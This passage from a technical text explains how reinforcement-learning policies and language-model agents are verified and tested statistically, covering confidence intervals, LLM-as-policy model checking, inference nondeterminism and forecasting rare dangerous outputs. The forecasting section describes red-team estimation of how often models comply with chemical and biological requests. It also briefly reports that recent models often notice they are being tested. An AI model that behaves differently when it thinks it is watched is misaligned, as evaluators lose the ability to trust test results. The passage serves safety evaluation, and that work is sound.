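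In the example, nine of ten policies are safe. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, puts the recipe's true rate of safe policies between 60% and 98% with 95% confidence. If all ten were safe, the interval would still be 72% to 100%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the same interval with 50 seeds, and when all 50 succeed, the interval is 92.9% to 100%.

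Each of the 52 seeds produced five of the 260 PPO robots, so the robots are not 260 separate trials in this sense. The 24 robots that passed the collision checks could have come from as few as 5 seeds or as many as 24, so between 10% and 46% of seeds produced at least one robot that passed.

Comparing two recipes takes more runs still. For a difference Δ between two averages, a standard formula for the number of seeds per recipe is

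n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a σ of about 5 percentage points in its own experiments, so detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per recipe and a gain of 2 points takes 99. For the share of safe policies, the numbers are worse: telling a recipe that works 90% of the time from one that works 95% of the time takes more than 400 training runs each.

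### Does picking the best policy bias the result?

Picking the best robot inflates its reported success rate if the team uses the same test to choose the robot and to report the rate. Suppose all 780 robots had a true success rate of exactly 96%, and a team tested each in 100 runs. About 13 would succeed every time by luck, and the team would pick one of these and report 100%. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured this kind of bias for training settings instead of policies. The bias grows with the number of settings compared and shrinks as each setting gets more seeds.

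Testing the chosen policy again on fresh data removes the bias. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) picks the best saved version of each policy on 50 simulated market paths and then tests it on 250 others. *REFINEPPO* (2026) also retests the version it picks, but on only ten episodes. The new score is a fair estimate for the chosen version, but not for the last version from training. Agarwal and colleagues found that one algorithm's apparent lead over another came from reporting the best score instead of the final one.

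A sound proof has no such bias. If a verifier proves that a robot never drives into an obstacle, the proof holds whether the team tried one candidate or 780. Training many policies and keeping one that passes is therefore reasonable. If a recipe gives a provably safe policy 10% of the time, 22 independent training runs have a 90% chance of producing at least one. The team should report both numbers, because someone who trains only once will probably not get a safe policy.

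However, selection can favour policies that pass the checks but navigate poorly. For example, a robot that never moves forward passes every collision check. Amir and colleagues therefore also measured the smallest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which a policy would still move forward. Of the two PPO policies that passed all six checks, one would still move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 metres away. The other needed at least 0.88 metres, so it could fail to reach a target close to an obstacle.

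## Language models verified as policies

A language model's actions are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up text, so it chooses among tens or hundreds of thousands of actions, compared with three for each navigation robot. Its state is all the text so far, including the instructions, the user's request and what the model has already written. A softmax gives every token a probability, and a program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A language model is therefore a stochastic policy, and developers now commonly train it in part by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the finished answer.

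Before the softmax, the program divides the logits by a number T, called the temperature:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a/T) / Σ_b exp(z_b/T)

With two tokens and a logit gap of 4.6, the less likely token has a probability of about 1% at T = 1 and 0.01% at T = 0.5. "Temperature 0" conventionally means always taking the most probable token.

An agent built on a language model acts through whole texts rather than single tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a loop in which the model writes a text, a program parses it into an action such as a database query or a refund, and the result becomes part of the next state. The probability of an action is the total probability of all texts the parser maps to it. Nobody can list all these texts, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens.

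This also means temperature 0 may not produce the agent's most likely action. Suppose the model answers with a single token: "LEFT" with probability 0.4, "UP" with probability 0.3 or "Up" with probability 0.3. If the parser ignores case, an agent that samples goes up 60% of the time, but at temperature 0 it always goes left.

### Turning each state into a prompt

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC to language models. For each state, the program writes a prompt that describes the task and the current state, and the model replies. A parser looks for the name of an action in the reply and can use a default if it finds none. COOL-MC then builds the induced Markov chain from these actions, as it does for other policies, and Storm checks it.

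One of the three tasks was Frozen Lake, a 4×4 grid with holes in the ice. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability one third and otherwise slides to either side. The prompt contains this rule, the positions of the holes and the goal, and an instruction to reply with only the action name.

| Policy | Probability of falling into water | States reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 billion weights) | 0.98 | 17 | 15,276 s |
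| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.97 | 17 | 13 s |
| Gemma 3n (E4B version) | 0.96 | 17 | 3 s |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 0.96 | 17 | 14 s |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0 | 4 | 0.5 s |
| Small network trained by reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 14 | under 1 s |

The first four models did hardly better than an agent that picks every direction at random, which falls in with a probability of about 0.986.

DeepSeek-R1 is the smallest of the five models but needed about 15 minutes per state, probably because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In a stock market game, it reached the five-hour limit without a result. All five were small open models from 2025, and the team ran them on its own computer without trying to find the best prompts, so their scores are not evidence of how today's strongest models would perform.

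The results also depend on the prompt and the parser. In a taxi game, DeepSeek-R1 never ran out of fuel, but two of its answers were unusable.

### Why Mistral scored zero

Mistral's score of 0 looks better than the trained network's 0.18, but its chain has only 4 reachable states and 10 transitions.

The agent starts in the top left corner. If it always answers UP, the edge of the grid blocks the move, and the agent stays where it is or slides left or right. It can therefore reach only the four cells of the top row. Each corner cell has two possible next cells, counting itself, and each middle cell has three, which makes 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10 transitions. Any other answer in the top row risks sliding or stepping down. In this layout, no other policy confines the agent to four cells with no risk of falling in.

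So Mistral never falls into the water, but it never reaches the goal either. The trained network falls in with probability 0.18, which is about as low as possible for an agent that keeps going until it either reaches the goal or falls in. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* gives 0.822 as the highest probability of reaching the goal under any policy, so such an agent has at least a 0.178 probability of falling in.

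A safety property therefore needs to be paired with a property about progress. For Frozen Lake, this could be P=? [ F goal ], which is 0 for Mistral. The same caution applies to the stock market game, where three of the models never went bankrupt, because a trader that always answers HOLD never goes bankrupt either.

### What a fixed seed verifies

Gross and Spieker had analysed the sampling versions of their three game policies by reading each action's probability. Gross and colleagues could not do this for the language models because Ollama, the program that ran them, did not provide token probabilities. They fixed the seed instead, so the same prompt always produced the same answer.

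Storm's result is exact for the deterministic policy this creates, but that policy contains only one sample per prompt. It is neither the distribution that users' responses are sampled from nor the policy that always picks the most likely token, and another seed could produce a different policy.

Suppose a language model controlling a taxi has to give 11 correct answers in a row, each in a different state, and gives each with probability 0.9. If it samples new answers on every trip, the taxi fails 69% of the time. With a fixed seed, the model checker reports a failure probability of either 0 or 1. If the draws for different prompts are independent, 31% of seeds produce a taxi that never fails, and a team that tested only one such seed would report a perfect score.

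Averaging the verdicts over many seeds would recover the 69% in this example, but only because the taxi never returns to a state. Suppose an agent in a doorway answers "wait" half the time and "go" half the time. If it samples a new answer each time, it soon leaves. If the seed is fixed, it gives the same answer whenever it sees the same prompt, so it waits forever with half of all seeds.

Sending each prompt many times and estimating the probability of each action would give a better approximation. The induced chain would then contain estimated numbers, like the sepsis model, and would need confidence intervals. If a program reveals token probabilities and the answer is a single word, the action probabilities could be computed directly. This would not work for a model that reasons before it answers, because too many lines of reasoning can lead to the same word.

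### Why answers vary at temperature 0

On a shared server, a language model's output is often not repeatable, even with a fixed seed or a temperature of 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which a large open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and 8 gave it as "New York City".

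This happens because a computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. Each logit comes from many long sums, so its value can also depend on the order.

A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch is large, the server can give each sum to a single processor core. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end. Splitting the sum changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. If two tokens have almost equal logits, the rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. The batch size depends on how busy the server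 is, which the user cannot see or control.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, generating 1,000 texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this approach, but that a single request for repeatable output can slow every other request in its batch. In its test, total output fell by 56%.

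A language model's answer to the same request can change even when the request isn't batched with those of other users. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines requests sent one at a time. Servers often store the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them later. This reuse changes how many tokens they process at once, which can change the answer.

Rounding affects statements about a model's token probabilities less than statements about its temperature-0 output, even though only the latter is supposed to be deterministic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 shift significantly between runs, while shifts near 0 or 1 are negligible. The softmax formula explains this pattern, because changing a token's logit by a small amount ε changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)ε, which is 0.25ε at p = 0.5 but only 0.01ε at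 p = 0.01. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, and a tiny shift can change which token that is.

### Forecasting rare outputs

Developers have to rely on statistics to estimate how often a large model gives a dangerous answer. The rule of three from the Racetrack case applies, but ruling out rare failures that still matter at the scale of real use takes too many queries. At a failure rate of one in a million, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

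*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to measure the chance that a model complies with a dangerous request, which the paper calls the query's elicitation probability. A model that refuses once might still comply one time in a thousand or one time in a billion. If the dangerous output is one particular sentence, multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives its probability without drawing any samples, even when that probability is extremely small.

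The forecast has four steps:

1. Compute the elicitation probability p for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, which gives the score ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

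(The paper prints the last formula with the sign of b reversed.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. The tails of many distributions approach the Gumbel distribution, in which this relationship is nearly linear.

For example, suppose a team tests 1,000 queries. The top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the top 0.1% of at least 10^−4. The size of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, as the queries become ten times rarer. If the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor at each further step, to 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 queries, 1.78 for 100,000 and 1.19 for a million. The worst of a million queries would then produce the dangerous output about 6.5% of the time, although the worst test query did so only about once in 10,000 attempts.

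Jones and colleagues also forecast two other quantities, which correspond to the two ways of running a policy. The first is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. For a question with two possible answers and a threshold of 0.5, this is the share of queries on which a model that always picks its most likely answer gives the bad one. The second applies when the model samples one answer per query. It is the probability of at least one bad answer among n queries:

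1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

This can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

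The new forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error was computed over the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Errors that large are plausible because the line is fitted to only ten points.

An attacker would accept harmful instructions in any wording, and no single multiplication gives the combined probability of every wording. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. They then predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

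Unlike the rule of three, the method gives an early warning but no bound with a stated chance of error. The largest test went up to 500,000 queries, which the researchers reached by reusing queries. They propose extending the line to millions or billions but did not test this. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers, but attackers adapt. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models often consider that they are being tested. Their sampled behaviour may therefore differ from their behaviour in use.

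### Letting the model write the network

A language model can also produce a policy that is much easier to verify than the model itself. In *Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), a language model receives the formal description of a task, the property the policy must satisfy and the shape of a small ReLU network. It then writes every weight of that network directly in its answer, without any training runs.

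This is possible because ReLUs can express simple rules exactly. If x is a whole number, then

ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x − 3)

is 1 when x is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. Another node can combine two such tests, u and v, into "both are true" with ReLU(u + v − 1). A large weight from that node to an action's output makes the network choose the action whenever the rule applies.

The program runs each network on a few states to check that it does what the language model specified, and then Storm verifies it. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, each wrote three networks per task for Frozen Lake, a taxi task and the stock market game. All 18 networks reached the best possible probability of success at the first stage, before the models received any feedback from Storm. For Frozen Lake, that probability is the 0.822 mentioned above. These results are only loosely comparable with the 2025 results,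 because the newer models are far larger and had the complete formal description.

One property in the study combines safety with progress. A taxi must complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel:

P>=1 [ !(passenger & fuel<4) U jobs_done=2 ]

A taxi that never moves fails this property. All six runs ended with a network that satisfies it. In one run, the original network already satisfied the property, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions. This raised the share to 98.4% but lowered the probability of satisfying the property from 1 to 0, presumably because the taxi always passes through one of the few states where the network still chooses a suboptimal action. After one round of feedback from Storm, the network satisfied the property again.

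Verification also covers only the property checked. Two of the six networks that completed two taxi jobs with probability 1 had probability 0 of completing three.

The language models ran on a cloud service at temperature 0, and their answers could still vary from call to call. This variation does not affect the verdicts, because each network is fixed once the language model has written it. However, the method suits only small networks, and the largest task had 16,496 states. It also requires a complete formal model of the task, which nobody has for writing software or answering customers.

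### Agents with long histories

Both the prompted models and the written networks are memoryless. Each prompt in the 2025 study contains only the current state, so the model gives the same answer regardless of the path to that state. Most agents in use keep a record of the conversation, their earlier actions and the results, all of which can influence the next action.

When an agent remembers its history, each history is a separate state in the induced chain. In Frozen Lake, each move has up to three outcomes, so such an agent could have 3^10 = 59,049 different histories after 10 steps, compared with 17 states for an agent without memory. For an agent that reads web pages or runs programs, the number of histories has no practical limit.

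Marzari and colleagues list verifying policies with memory as an open problem. For networks that store their history as internal numbers, a verifier must determine whether any real history could produce numbers that lead to an unsafe action. Bounds on those numbers usually include combinations that no real history produces, so a counterexample may be false. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, instead read a history of varying length. Solvers for ReLU networks also assume that the network consists of linear pieces, which is not true of a transformer's attention mechanism.

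Statistical testing also works for agents with memory, but giving every run the same conditions is harder. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing a seed does not keep a web page or a database unchanged, and they suggest replaying recorded responses or working on a snapshot. A recording covers only the actions the agent took in the recorded run, so a run that takes a different action needs a simulated environment. If an agent keeps notes between tasks, every test has to start with the same notes, and the measured failure rate may no longer hold once the agent has added to them.
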